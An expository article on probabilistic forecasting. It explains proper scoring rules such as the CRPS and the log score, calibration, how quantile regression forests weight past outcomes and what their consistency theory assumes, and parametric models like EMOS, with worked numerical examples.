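# Quantile regression forests and parametric models in probabilistic forecasting

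## Forecast distributions and how they are scored

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every value that an uncertain quantity might take, while a point forecast gives a single number. Meteorologists issue probabilistic forecasts for temperature and wind speed, banks use them to judge portfolio risk, and the Bank of England publishes its inflation forecast in this form. Forecasters can build one from past data in two broad ways. With a parametric model, they choose a family of distributions, such as the normal, and let its few parameters (a centre and a spread) depend on what they know beforehand. With a quantile regression forest, or QRF, they choose no family. The forest finds past cases that resemble the new one and uses the distribution of their outcomes as the forecast. Because a QRF needs so few assumptions, researchers often use it as a baseline. A parametric model built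 on good knowledge of the subject sometimes forecasts better than a QRF, but determining when it does requires first defining what makes one forecast better than another.

### One temperature forecast

Suppose a forecaster describes tomorrow's maximum temperature by a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of this forecast, $F(z)$, is the probability of a temperature of at most $z$. For example, $F(22)$ is about 0.84. The quantile at level $\alpha$, written $F^{-1}(\alpha)$, is the temperature at which the CDF equals $\alpha$. Here the 0.1 quantile is 17.4 °C and the 0.9 quantile is 22.6 °C, and the range between them is an 80% prediction interval.

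The forecaster presumably based the values 20 and 2 on covariates, which are quantities known at forecast time that help to predict the outcome, such as today's temperature, the month and the output of a weather model. The forecaster learns how these relate to temperature from training data, a record of past days with their covariates and outcomes. Test data are further days not used in the fitting. The target is the true distribution of the outcome given the covariates, with CDF $G$. Nobody observes $G$. Each day yields only one temperature, so the forecaster has to judge a whole forecast distribution against a single value.

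### Pinball loss, CRPS and log score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number. In what follows that number is a penalty, so lower is better. (Some authors, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign.)

The pinball loss scores a single quantile. If the forecast for level $\alpha$ is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

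$$
\rho_\alpha(q,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}
$$

For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 when the outcome is one degree above $q$ and only 0.1 when it is one degree below. Because of this asymmetry, the true quantile minimizes the expected loss. If $q$ rises slightly, the loss grows at rate $1-\alpha$ when the outcome is below $q$, which happens with probability $G(q)$, and shrinks at rate $\alpha$ otherwise. The expected loss therefore changes at rate $G(q)-\alpha$, which is zero exactly when $q$ is the true $\alpha$ quantile.

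The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution:

$$
\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .
$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 0 to the left of the outcome and 1 from the outcome onwards. It is the CDF of a perfect forecast, which puts all its probability on the value that occurred. The CRPS therefore measures the squared gap between the forecast CDF and this step, integrated over all temperatures. It has the same unit as the outcome, and for a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error. If tomorrow's maximum is 23 °C, the example forecast scores about 2.0 degrees, while a point forecast of 20 °C would score 3 degrees.

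The log score is $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the density of the forecast. It depends only on the density at the observed value, so probability placed on nearby values does not improve the score. It also penalizes outcomes far from the forecast much more heavily than the CRPS does. If a cold front had held the temperature to 10 °C, the example forecast would have had a CRPS of 8.9 and a log score of 14.1, compared with 2.0 and 2.7 for the outcome of 23 °C. For outcomes far from the centre of a normal forecast, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, while the log score grows with the square of the error.

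For comparisons that involve a QRF there is a more practical difference. The forest's forecast consists of past outcomes $y_i$ with weights $w_i$ that sum to one. Its CDF is a staircase and has no density, so the log score does not apply without some extra smoothing. The CRPS has no such trouble, as Koster and Krüger (2024), in *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, point out. An equivalent formula for it needs only absolute differences:

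$$
\mathrm{CRPS}=\sum_i w_i\,|y_i-y|-\tfrac12\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,|y_i-y_j| .
$$

Parametric forecasts often have closed formulas too, so the two kinds of model can meet on equal terms.

### How the CRPS adds up the pinball losses

Many studies report pinball losses at a handful of levels, others report the CRPS, and the two are closely related. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels:

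$$
\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\alpha\bigl(F^{-1}(\alpha),y\bigr)\,d\alpha .
$$

The proof in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) takes a few lines. Write the pinball loss as $(\mathbf 1\{y\le q\}-\alpha)(q-y)$ and substitute $u=F^{-1}(\alpha)$, so that $\alpha=F(u)$ and $d\alpha=f(u)\,du$. The right-hand side becomes

$$
2\int\bigl(\mathbf 1\{y\le u\}-F(u)\bigr)(u-y)f(u)\,du .
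$$

The derivative of $(\mathbf 1\{y\le u\}-F(u))^2$ is $-2(\mathbf 1\{y\le u\}-F(u))f(u)$ for $u\ne y$. Integration by parts then leaves the integral of this square over $u$, which is the CRPS. The boundary terms vanish if the forecast has a finite mean.

A method that outputs only quantiles can still be scored with an approximate CRPS. *CRPS Learning* (2021) averages the pinball loss over a dense, even grid of levels, typically the 99 percentiles, and doubles the result. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024) omits the doubling, which doesn't change how methods rank but makes its scores half as large as those in papers that include it.

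### Why the true distribution cannot lose, and why that settles little

Fix a threshold $z$. Whether the outcome falls at or below it is a coin flip with probability $G(z)$, and the expected squared gap between $F(z)$ and the result of that flip is $(F(z)-G(z))^2+G(z)(1-G(z))$. Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS of the forecast $F$ when $G$ is true:

$$
\int\bigl(F(z)-G(z)\bigr)^2dz+\int G(z)\bigl(1-G(z)\bigr)dz .
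$$

The second term is the same for every forecaster. It measures the uncertainty about the weather that remains once the covariates are known. The first term is the excess score, the amount by which the expected score of $F$ exceeds that of the true distribution $G$. It equals the integrated squared difference between the two curves, so it is zero when $F=G$ and positive otherwise. For the log score, the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\int g\log(g/f)$, where $f$ and $g$ are the densities of $F$ and $G$, and it is also zero only when $F=G$.

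Statisticians call a score strictly proper when only the true distribution minimises its expected value. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Some plausible scores are not strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery show that if forecasts were scored by their density at the outcome, with higher values being better, someone who believed in a standard normal distribution would expect to score better by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around zero.

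Under a proper scoring rule, the true distribution gets the best score in the long run, but this doesn't determine which of two estimated models will score better. Both have a positive excess score relative to the truth, and the size of the excess depends on how far the model's assumptions are from reality and how well the training data determine what is left to estimate. *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the excess of a fitted forecast as an average over new covariate values and possible training samples. A method with the wrong shape but little estimation error can score better than one that would find the right shape with unlimited data, and the reverse can also happen.

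The choice of score can also determine which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose the true distribution for tomorrow's temperature is normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. Forecaster A has the right mean but a standard deviation of only 1 °C, and forecaster B has the right standard deviation but a mean of 21 °C. A's expected CRPS exceeds that of the true distribution by about 0.09 °C and B's by about 0.14 °C, so A ranks higher. On the log score, the excess is 0.81 for A and 0.13 for B, so B ranks much higher, because A gives so little density to ordinary temperatures. Collecting more data would not make the two scores agree.

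Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that such reversals cannot occur when both models are correctly specified (some setting of their parameters gives the true distribution), neither has estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Real comparisons hardly ever meet all of these conditions. In Patton's example of point forecasts of US inflation, the Federal Reserve staff beat a panel of professional forecasters on squared error, and the panel beat a survey of consumers, but the order changed under other scores that are just as legitimate for forecasts of a mean. So a claim that a parametric model beats a forest, or loses to one, should always include the name of the score.

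### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasters check calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, to learn what is wrong with a forecast, which an average score does not show. For example, 80% intervals are calibrated if they contain the outcome on 80% of days. The usual check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), $F(y)$, which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome. When the forecasts match the true distributions, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, since too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

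A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for a perfect forecast, as a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution, and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The simulation compares four imaginary forecasters. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and uses it correctly. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The other two know $\mu$ but distort it.

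| Forecaster | Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Normal, mean $\mu$, variance 1 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | Mean off by +½ or −½, or standard deviation 1.3, at random | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | Half the true distribution, half a copy shifted by +1 or −1 at random | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
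| Climatological | Normal, mean 0, variance 2 | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

All four histograms look flat, and all four sets of intervals have about the right coverage. The forecasts differ in sharpness, or how concentrated they are. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and proper scores reflect both.

For the climatological forecaster, who cannot see $\mu$, a normal distribution with variance 2 is the true distribution and has zero excess score. It still scores much worse than the forecast of someone with one more covariate. The true distribution is unbeatable only among forecasts based on the same covariates, and finding a better covariate can improve the score more than any refinement of the distribution's shape.

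### Skill scores

A CRPS of 0.56 means little by itself, because some quantities are harder to predict than others. A skill score expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a proportion:

$$
\text{skill}=\frac{S_{\text{ref}}-S}{S_{\text{ref}}-S_{\text{opt}}} ,
$$

where $S$ is the forecaster's average score, $S_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's, and $S_{\text{opt}}$ that of a forecast which names each outcome exactly. For the CRPS $S_{\text{opt}}$ is zero, and the formula becomes $1-S/S_{\text{ref}}$. With the climatological forecaster as the reference, the ideal forecaster in the simulation has a skill of $1-0.56/0.78$, or about 28%. That is the ceiling for anyone who knows only $\mu$, so a skill score well short of 100% need not signal a poor model. Gneiting and Raftery add a technical warning: skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. They also warn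 against comparing scores from different sets of cases, since one set may simply have been easier.

### Testing on later data, and telling luck from skill

A flexible enough method can fit the noise in its training data, so a good score on those data is weak evidence that it forecasts well. For time series, the test data should come after the training data, as they do in real use. If the test days are instead chosen at random, the training set will usually include the days just before and after each one. Neighbouring days are similar, so the model can interpolate between known values, which is much easier than forecasting. It may also learn from later data about a change that no forecaster could have known about at the time.

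Koster and Krüger follow this order when they predict German salaries, training on 2015–2018 and testing on 2019. Their forecast for a 47-year-old man in finance shows why the order matters for a forest in particular. Three of the five past cases with the largest weight in his forecast were his own earlier years. Under a random split, his later salaries could have been among those five.

Patton notes that rankings can switch in a finite test sample through sampling variation alone. The standard way to account for this is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It takes the average difference between the two models' scores over the test cases and divides it by its standard error. Suppose model A's CRPS is lower than model B's by 0.02 degrees on average over a year, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{365}\approx0.026$,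 which is larger than A's advantage, so this result is not a good reason to prefer A. If the differences persist from day to day, as they often do, the standard error has to be larger still, because the year holds less information than 365 independent days would.

### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

People who favour forests often call them distribution-free, a term with two easily confused meanings. In the weaker sense, a method assumes no family of distributions for the outcome. In the stronger sense, used in conformal prediction, it also guarantees a certain average coverage whatever the true distribution is.

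Conformal prediction can correct the intervals of almost any model. The forecaster holds back some cases from the fitting, records how far each outcome falls outside the model's interval (negative if it falls inside), and widens or narrows all future intervals by a suitable quantile of these misses. With 99 held-back cases and a target of 90%, that is the 90th smallest miss. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the adjusted interval contains the outcome with at least 90% probability. This probability is an average over cases, so coverage can still be too low on stormy days and too high on calm ones. Exchangeability is also doubtful in a time series that drifts.

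A QRF alone is distribution-free only in the weaker sense that it assumes no shape for the distribution. It does not guarantee that its 90% intervals cover 90% of new outcomes. Forecasters who want that guarantee have to add the conformal step, as *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* does for both a quantile forest and a linear quantile model.

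## How a quantile regression forest builds its forecast

A QRF forecasts with the outcomes of past cases, so it only has to determine how much weight to give each one. The weights come from a random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 to predict the mean of an outcome by averaging many decision trees. In *Quantile Regression Forests*, Meinshausen (2006) showed that the same trees, grown in the same way, can also estimate the whole distribution of the outcome.

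### Growing the trees

A decision tree divides the training cases into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about their covariates. For waiting times at a clinic, the first question might be whether more than three people were already in the queue. The final groups are called leaves. The answers to the same questions place a new case in exactly one leaf of each tree.

Trees grown from the same data by the same rules would be identical, and averaging them would achieve nothing. Breiman's method therefore adds randomness in two places. It grows each tree on a bootstrap sample of $n$ cases drawn with replacement from the $n$ training cases, so some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. At every split, it considers only a few randomly chosen covariates.

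Among these candidates, the computer looks for the covariate and the cut point that reduce the squared error most. If a group $A$ of $N$ cases would split into a left part $L$ and a right part $R$, the reduction is

$$
\frac1N\Bigl[\sum_{i\in A}(Y_i-\bar Y_A)^2-\sum_{i\in L}(Y_i-\bar Y_L)^2-\sum_{i\in R}(Y_i-\bar Y_R)^2\Bigr],
$$

where $\bar Y$ is the mean outcome of each group. Suppose six patients waited 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 20 minutes, and the length of the queue happens to put them in the same order. Their squared deviations from the common mean add up to 214.8. A cut in the middle brings the total down to 93.3, but a cut that isolates the patient who waited 20 minutes brings it down to 37.2, so the tree would make that one. If every leaf has to hold at least two cases, the best remaining cut puts 9 and 20 together, with a total of 81.5.

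The criterion compares only means, so it can miss a covariate that changes only the spread of the outcomes. Some later forests address this with other splitting rules. Splitting continues until a stopping rule applies, usually a minimum number of cases per leaf.

### From leaves to a distribution

To predict a mean, a random forest needs to store only the average outcome of each leaf. A QRF keeps all the outcomes. Let $x$ be the covariates of the new case, $\theta_t$ the random choices behind tree $t$, and $R_{\ell(x,\theta_t)}$ the region of covariate values that belongs to the leaf where $x$ lands. Within that tree, Meinshausen gives every training case in the leaf the same weight and all others none:

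$$
w_i(x,\theta_t)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{X_i\in R_{\ell(x,\theta_t)}\}}{\#\{j:X_j\in R_{\ell(x,\theta_t)}\}} .
$$

The forest weight is the average over the $k$ trees,

$$
w_i(x)=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^k w_i(x,\theta_t),
$$

and the forecast CDF adds up the weights of all outcomes at or below $y$:

$$
\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(x)\,\mathbf 1\{Y_i\le y\}.
$$

The justification is short. The probability that $Y\le y$ is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when $Y\le y$ and 0 otherwise. A random forest estimates means by weighted averages, so the same weights should also serve for this one, at every $y$. The forecast quantile is the smallest value at which the CDF reaches the required level:

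$$
\hat Q_\alpha(x)=\inf\{y:\hat F(y\mid x)\ge\alpha\}.
$$

This example uses the same six waiting times and a forest of three trees. A new patient lands in a leaf with the outcomes {3, 5, 8} in the first tree, {5, 8} in the second and {5, 8, 9, 20} in the third.

| Outcome (minutes) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest weight | Forecast CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/36 | 0.11 |
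| 5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 13/36 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 13/36 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/36 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/36 | 1.00 |

The outcomes 5 and 8 get the most weight because they share a leaf with the new patient in all three trees. A case also gets more weight when the leaf it shares is small. The outcomes 3, 9 and 20 each share only one leaf with the new patient, but 3 gets more weight than the other two because its leaf has three members instead of four.

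The mean of the forecast is 7.44 minutes. The CDF first reaches 0.5 at 8, which is therefore the median, and it first reaches 0.95 at 20. No quantile of a QRF can lie above the largest training outcome. If the patient then waits 10 minutes, the CRPS adds up the squared gaps between the forecast CDF and the step at 10, each multiplied by its width:

$$
\frac{4^2\cdot 2+17^2\cdot 3+30^2\cdot 1+33^2\cdot 1+3^2\cdot 10}{36^2}\approx 2.30 \text{ minutes}.
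$$

Averaging the weights and averaging the trees' own predictions give the same mean. The three leaf means are 5.33, 6.5 and 10.5, and their average is again 7.44. The two methods can give different quantiles, however. By the same rule, the medians of the three leaves are 5, 5 and 8, with an average of 6, while the median of the combined distribution is 8. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016) explain in *Generalized Random Forests* that averaging the weights is better for targets other than the mean because single-tree estimates of those targets are generally biased as well as noisy, and averaging the estimates removes only the noise.

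Software does not always follow Meinshausen's 2006 formulas exactly. His weights count every training case in a leaf, including cases left out of that tree's bootstrap sample. *Random forest estimation of conditional distribution functions and conditional quantiles* (Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps, 2020) also studies a version that counts only the bootstrap sample. If the second tree's sample had contained the outcome 5 twice and 8 once, this version would give them weights of 2/3 and 1/3 in that tree, instead of 1/2 each.

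As a shortcut, Meinshausen's own R package stores one randomly chosen outcome per leaf, according to its manual, also titled *Quantile Regression Forests* (Meinshausen and Michel, 2026). A forest of 1,000 trees then yields 1,000 values for each new case, and their unweighted distribution is the forecast. On average, this gives the same CDF as the weights do, but with a random error whose standard deviation is at most 0.016 for 1,000 trees. This error is harmless near the median but matters more for a 99% quantile.

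### Crossing quantiles and the log score

Methods that fit each quantile level separately can produce a 90% quantile below the 80% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. A QRF cannot do this, because all its quantiles come from one CDF that never decreases. Each quantile is the smallest value at which the CDF reaches that level, and the CDF can't reach 0.9 at a lower value than it reaches 0.8. Meinshausen mentions that growing a separate forest for each level might improve the scores slightly, but it would take more computing and lose this guarantee.

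The log score requires a smoothed version of this staircase CDF. Without smoothing, the score would be infinite for a wait of 10 minutes, which did not occur in the training data. The usual method replaces each past outcome with a narrow bell curve of the same weight and adds up the curves. The analyst has to choose the width of the curves, and the score depends on that choice. With normal curves of standard deviation 0.5, 1 and 2 minutes, the log score for a wait of 10 minutes is 4.70, 3.23 and 2.79, respectively. The forest is the same in all three cases, so comparing the log scores of a QRF and a parametric model partly tests the smoothing.

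### Leaf size, candidate covariates and out-of-bag cases

Leaf size acts like the width of a smoothing window. If the leaves were so large that no tree split, every training case would have weight $1/n$ and every new case would get the same forecast. Smaller leaves concentrate the weights on cases that resemble the new one more closely, but fewer outcomes then determine the distribution, and its tails become less reliable first. With about 20 outcomes, for example, the estimated 95% quantile is roughly the largest one.

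The number of candidate covariates per split, which software usually calls mtry, controls how much the trees differ. If every covariate is a candidate at every split, the strongest ones dominate all the trees, and the same neighbours recur from tree to tree. With few candidates, the trees vary more and use weaker covariates more often, but many splits will use covariates unrelated to the outcome. Common defaults are a third of the covariates or the square root of their number. Meinshausen found that results stayed near their best over a wide range of mtry and were not very sensitive to leaf size, though he repeats a warning from earlier work that growing trees until every leaf is pure may overfit.

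Forecasters can tune both settings without setting data aside. Each training case is missing from the bootstrap samples of roughly 37% of the trees and is called "out of bag" for those trees. They can forecast it almost as if it were new, and forecasters can compare settings by the average score of these forecasts. With Meinshausen's weights, they also have to remove the case's own outcome from the leaf, since it would otherwise contribute to its own forecast. In a time series, out-of-bag scores have the same weakness as scores on randomly chosen test days, because the trees that were not trained on a given Tuesday were mostly trained on the Monday and the Wednesday.

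### How many of the weights matter

With large training sets, a forecast can involve hundreds of past outcomes. In the salary data of Koster and Krüger, the forecast for the 47-year-old man in finance puts some weight on 171 training cases, but the five largest weights add up to 0.47. Koster and Krüger therefore tried setting all but the $k$ largest weights to zero and rescaling those $k$ to sum to one. In the clinic example, keeping the two largest weights would leave 5 and 8 minutes with a probability of one half each. That forecast scores worse than the full one if the patient waits 10 minutes (a CRPS of 2.75 against 2.30) and better if the patient waits 6 minutes (0.75 against 0.91).

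They tested this on 18 datasets covering subjects from house prices to taxi tips, training on 70% of each and testing on the rest. Each forest had 1,000 fully grown trees. The table gives the median change across datasets compared with the full forest.

| Outcomes kept | CRPS | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +25% | +22% |
| 5 | +14% | +12% |
| 10 | +5% | +2% |
| 20 | 0% | −2% |
| 50 | −2% | −5% |

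Keeping 50 outcomes lowered the CRPS on 12 of the 18 datasets, even though most of the training sets had thousands of cases. The main reason is that the weights are very unequal. On 14 of the datasets, the 50 largest add up to more than half of the total on average. One exception is the dataset of delays on Zurich's public transport, with about 765,000 training cases. The three largest weights there add up to only 0.015, because the covariates are weak predictors of the delay and the forest finds no close neighbours. Dropping most of the weights therefore loses information, and keeping only the top three raised the CRPS by 33%.

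A forecast can improve when it drops some of the data behind it. Koster and Krüger explain this with a model in which the forest estimates a set of true weights with error. If it estimates the large weights well and the many small ones poorly, setting the small ones to zero removes more noise than information. This can help even when the small weights are right on average. Part of the benefit may depend on the forest's settings. When Koster and Krüger tuned leaf size and mtry for the full forest, the median loss of accuracy from keeping only three outcomes rose from 25% to 31%. It fell to 20% when they tuned them for the three-outcome version.

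### What the consistency theorem assumes

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the truth as the training set grows. Meinshausen's theorem makes this claim for the whole distribution. For every fixed $x$,

$$
\sup_y\bigl|\hat F(y\mid x)-F(y\mid x)\bigr|\to 0
$$

in probability as $n\to\infty$, where $F$ is now the true CDF. Besides independent observations, the theorem has five assumptions:

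1. The covariates are uniform on the unit cube. (A density that stays between two positive constants would do as well.)
2. Each leaf holds a vanishing share of the training cases, but a growing number of them.
3. At every split, each covariate has at least some fixed positive probability of being the one used, and both sides of the split receive at least a fixed proportion of the cases.
4. The true CDF changes gradually with the covariates: the change is at most a constant times the distance between them.
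5. The true CDF is strictly increasing in $y$, which is what carries the result over from the CDF to its quantiles.

The proof replaces each outcome by its own true quantile level, $U_i=F(Y_i\mid X_i)$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The error of the forest then has two parts:

$$
\Bigl[\sum_i w_i(x)\mathbf 1\{U_i\le F(y\mid x)\}-F(y\mid x)\Bigr]+\sum_i w_i(x)\bigl[\mathbf 1\{U_i\le F(y\mid X_i)\}-\mathbf 1\{U_i\le F(y\mid x)\}\bigr].
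$$

The first part is sampling noise. No weight can exceed one divided by the size of the smallest leaf, so as the leaves gain more cases, the influence of any single case becomes negligible and the noise averages out. The second part is the error from using outcomes from patients or days that differ slightly from the new one. It disappears because assumption 3 makes the leaves narrow in every direction and assumption 4 ensures that near neighbours have nearly the same distribution.

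Meinshausen notes that the theorem does not distinguish useful covariates from irrelevant ones, gives no rate of convergence, and holds for any number of trees, even one, so it cannot explain why a large forest does so much better than a single tree.

The argument about the first part works if the weights are fixed, or at least do not depend on the outcomes. In a real forest they do, because the algorithm uses the same outcomes to choose the splits and to fill the leaves. Even if a covariate is pure noise, a search over many cut points will find one that happens to separate long waits from short ones, and the leaves will then show a difference that does not exist. Given the weights, the $U_i$ in a leaf are therefore no longer a fair sample from the uniform distribution. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps point out that the 2006 proof treats the weights as constants, so it does not strictly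 cover splits chosen with the same outcomes. They also find it unrealistic to require that every covariate, however uninformative, have a positive chance of being used at each split.

Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps's own proof allows both bootstrap samples and splits that depend on the outcomes, but it requires leaves to grow at least as fast as $\sqrt n\,(\ln n)^{\beta}$ with $\beta>1$. With a constant of one, that means more than 900 cases per leaf when $n=10{,}000$, whereas Meinshausen used leaves of slightly more than 10. The proof does not fix the constant, so the condition does not imply a particular leaf size for a given $n$. The proof also requires the true CDF to vary less and less within each leaf. They verify this for outcomes of the form $Y=m(X)+\varepsilon$, with independent covariates, noise $\varepsilon$ that does not depend on them, and a broad class of functions $m$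 that includes sums and many products. The covariates in this model only shift the distribution. When they also change its spread or shape, which is where a distributional forecast is most useful, the condition remains an assumption.

The class excludes some functions because a method that chooses one cut at a time can miss them. For example, waits might be long when two independent covariates are both above average or both below, and short otherwise. Neither covariate alone changes the mean, so no first cut reduces the squared error except by luck, although two successive cuts would reveal the whole pattern.

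### Honest forests

Another way to close the gap is to grow "honest" trees, in which the outcomes that fill the leaves were not used to choose the splits. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, do this with double-sample trees, and Athey and colleagues use the same idea for quantiles. For each tree, the algorithm draws a subsample without replacement and randomly divides it in half. One half determines the splits, and the other supplies the outcomes and their weights. A split that fits chance patterns in the first half doesn't distort the outcomes in the second, because they are a fresh sample. Over many trees, every case is used in both roles.

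Athey and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles are consistent if the trees are honest, the subsamples become a vanishing share of the data as it grows, and the splits meet conditions much like Meinshausen's third assumption. For suitable subsample sizes, the estimates are also approximately normally distributed around the true quantile. This allows a confidence interval for the 90% quantile, for example, which differs from a prediction interval for the next outcome. In a simulation with 2,000 cases and 40 covariates, only one of which mattered, their honest forest gave smoother quantile curves than Meinshausen's. When they turned honesty off, the curves fluctuated as much as his.

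Most later theory still assumes honest trees. Bladt and Lemvig (2026), in *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests*, use elementary arguments to prove that even a single honest tree is consistent for the mean if its leaf shrinks in every direction while the expected number of cases in it grows without limit. The result also applies to the CDF at any one threshold, which is the mean of a variable equal to 0 or 1. *Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests* (2025) studies quantile forests directly and also assumes honest trees.

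An honest forest uses half of each subsample to choose the splits and the other half to fill the leaves, so it has less data for each step. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, measured the effect on accuracy across 7,500 benchmark datasets for a related task, estimating how the effect of a treatment differs between people. Honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. They did reasonably well when the differences were small or hard to detect, and worst when there was a strong pattern to find. It is unclear how far the 27% figure carries over to quantiles, but the mechanism is the same. The forest with the best theoretical support may therefore not score best, and anyone reporting a QRF baseline should state whether the forest is honest.

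### The tests of 2006

Meinshausen compared the QRF with linear quantile regression, with and without interactions between covariates, and with single quantile regression trees that were constant, linear or quadratic within each leaf. The five datasets were small by current standards: house prices in Boston (506 cases), ozone levels (366), the age of abalone (500), the working time needed to buy a Big Mac in various cities (69), and fuel use in American states (51). Meinshausen did not tune the forests, which each had 1,000 trees, more than 10 cases in each leaf, and a third of the covariates considered at each split. He scored the methods by their pinball loss at seven quantile levels (0.005, 0.025, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.975 and 0.995), using five-fold cross-validation.

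No rival method was significantly better than the QRF on any dataset, and the QRF was often significantly better. The rival tree methods needed a new tree for every quantile level, and quantiles from the rival methods could cross. Linear regression with interactions did surprisingly well at moderate quantile levels but usually did worse than the QRF at extreme ones. Its disadvantage at the extreme levels grew when Meinshausen added a shuffled copy of each covariate as noise. The QRF's scores held up well even though this doubled the number of covariates.

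The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. With 51 states, one expects only about 0.25 observations above the 99.5% quantile, so the data can hardly separate good forecasts from bad ones at that level. Coverage also varied, with the 95% intervals containing 98% of the Boston house prices but only about 90% of the fuel figures. Most importantly for the comparison with parametric models, none of the competing methods assumed a family of distributions, and nobody had used knowledge of the subject to choose their covariates. The tests give good reason to prefer the QRF to other general-purpose methods of its time, but they don't show how it would perform against a model built for the problem at hand.

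## How a parametric model builds its forecast

To build a parametric model, the forecaster first chooses a formula that fixes most of the shape of the forecast distribution and how it depends on the covariates, then estimates a few coefficients from past outcomes. A forest learns both the shape and the dependence from the outcomes themselves.

### A worked example from weather forecasting

Weather services run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of such a set of runs, called an ensemble, gives some idea of the uncertainty, but ensembles are usually biased and too narrow. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced a regression that corrects both faults, known as EMOS. A simple version for temperature uses only the mean $m$ and the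 standard deviation $s$ of the runs. Its forecast is a normal distribution with

$$
\mu=a+b\,m,\qquad \log\sigma=c+d\log s .
$$

Suppose the fitted coefficients are $a=1$, $b=0.9$, $c=0.2$ and $d=0.5$. On a day with $m=10$ °C and $s=2$ °C, the forecast mean is $1+0.9\cdot10=10$ °C and the standard deviation is $\exp(0.2+0.5\log2)\approx1.73$ °C. The 90% interval is $10\pm1.645\cdot1.73$, or 7.2 to 12.8 °C. With these coefficients, the forecast standard deviation is larger than the ensemble spread $s$ when $s$ is below about 1.5 °C and smaller than $s$ when $s$ is above that.

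The CRPS of a normal forecast has a closed formula. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the CDF and density of the standard normal distribution,

$$
\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\Bigl[z\bigl(2\Phi(z)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac1{\sqrt\pi}\Bigr].
$$

If the temperature turns out to be 12 °C, then $z\approx1.16$ and the score is about 1.24 °C.

### Family, link, covariates and dynamics

The family determines which outcomes are possible and how quickly the tails thin out. These four are common:

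| Family | Typical use | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Temperature and other roughly symmetric quantities | Mean, standard deviation |
| Gamma | Waiting times and other positive, right-skewed quantities | Shape, scale |
| Normal, censored at zero | Rainfall, which is often exactly zero | Location and scale of the underlying normal |
| Negative binomial | Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows | Mean, dispersion |

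Censoring moves all the probability below zero onto zero. A normal forecast with a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm gives a 25% chance of negative rainfall, which censoring turns into a 25% chance of a dry day. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) lists closed-form CRPS formulas for all four families and many others. The choice of family does not always matter much. In the paper's example of three-day rainfall in Innsbruck, censored normal, logistic and Student's t models differed only slightly in CRPS.

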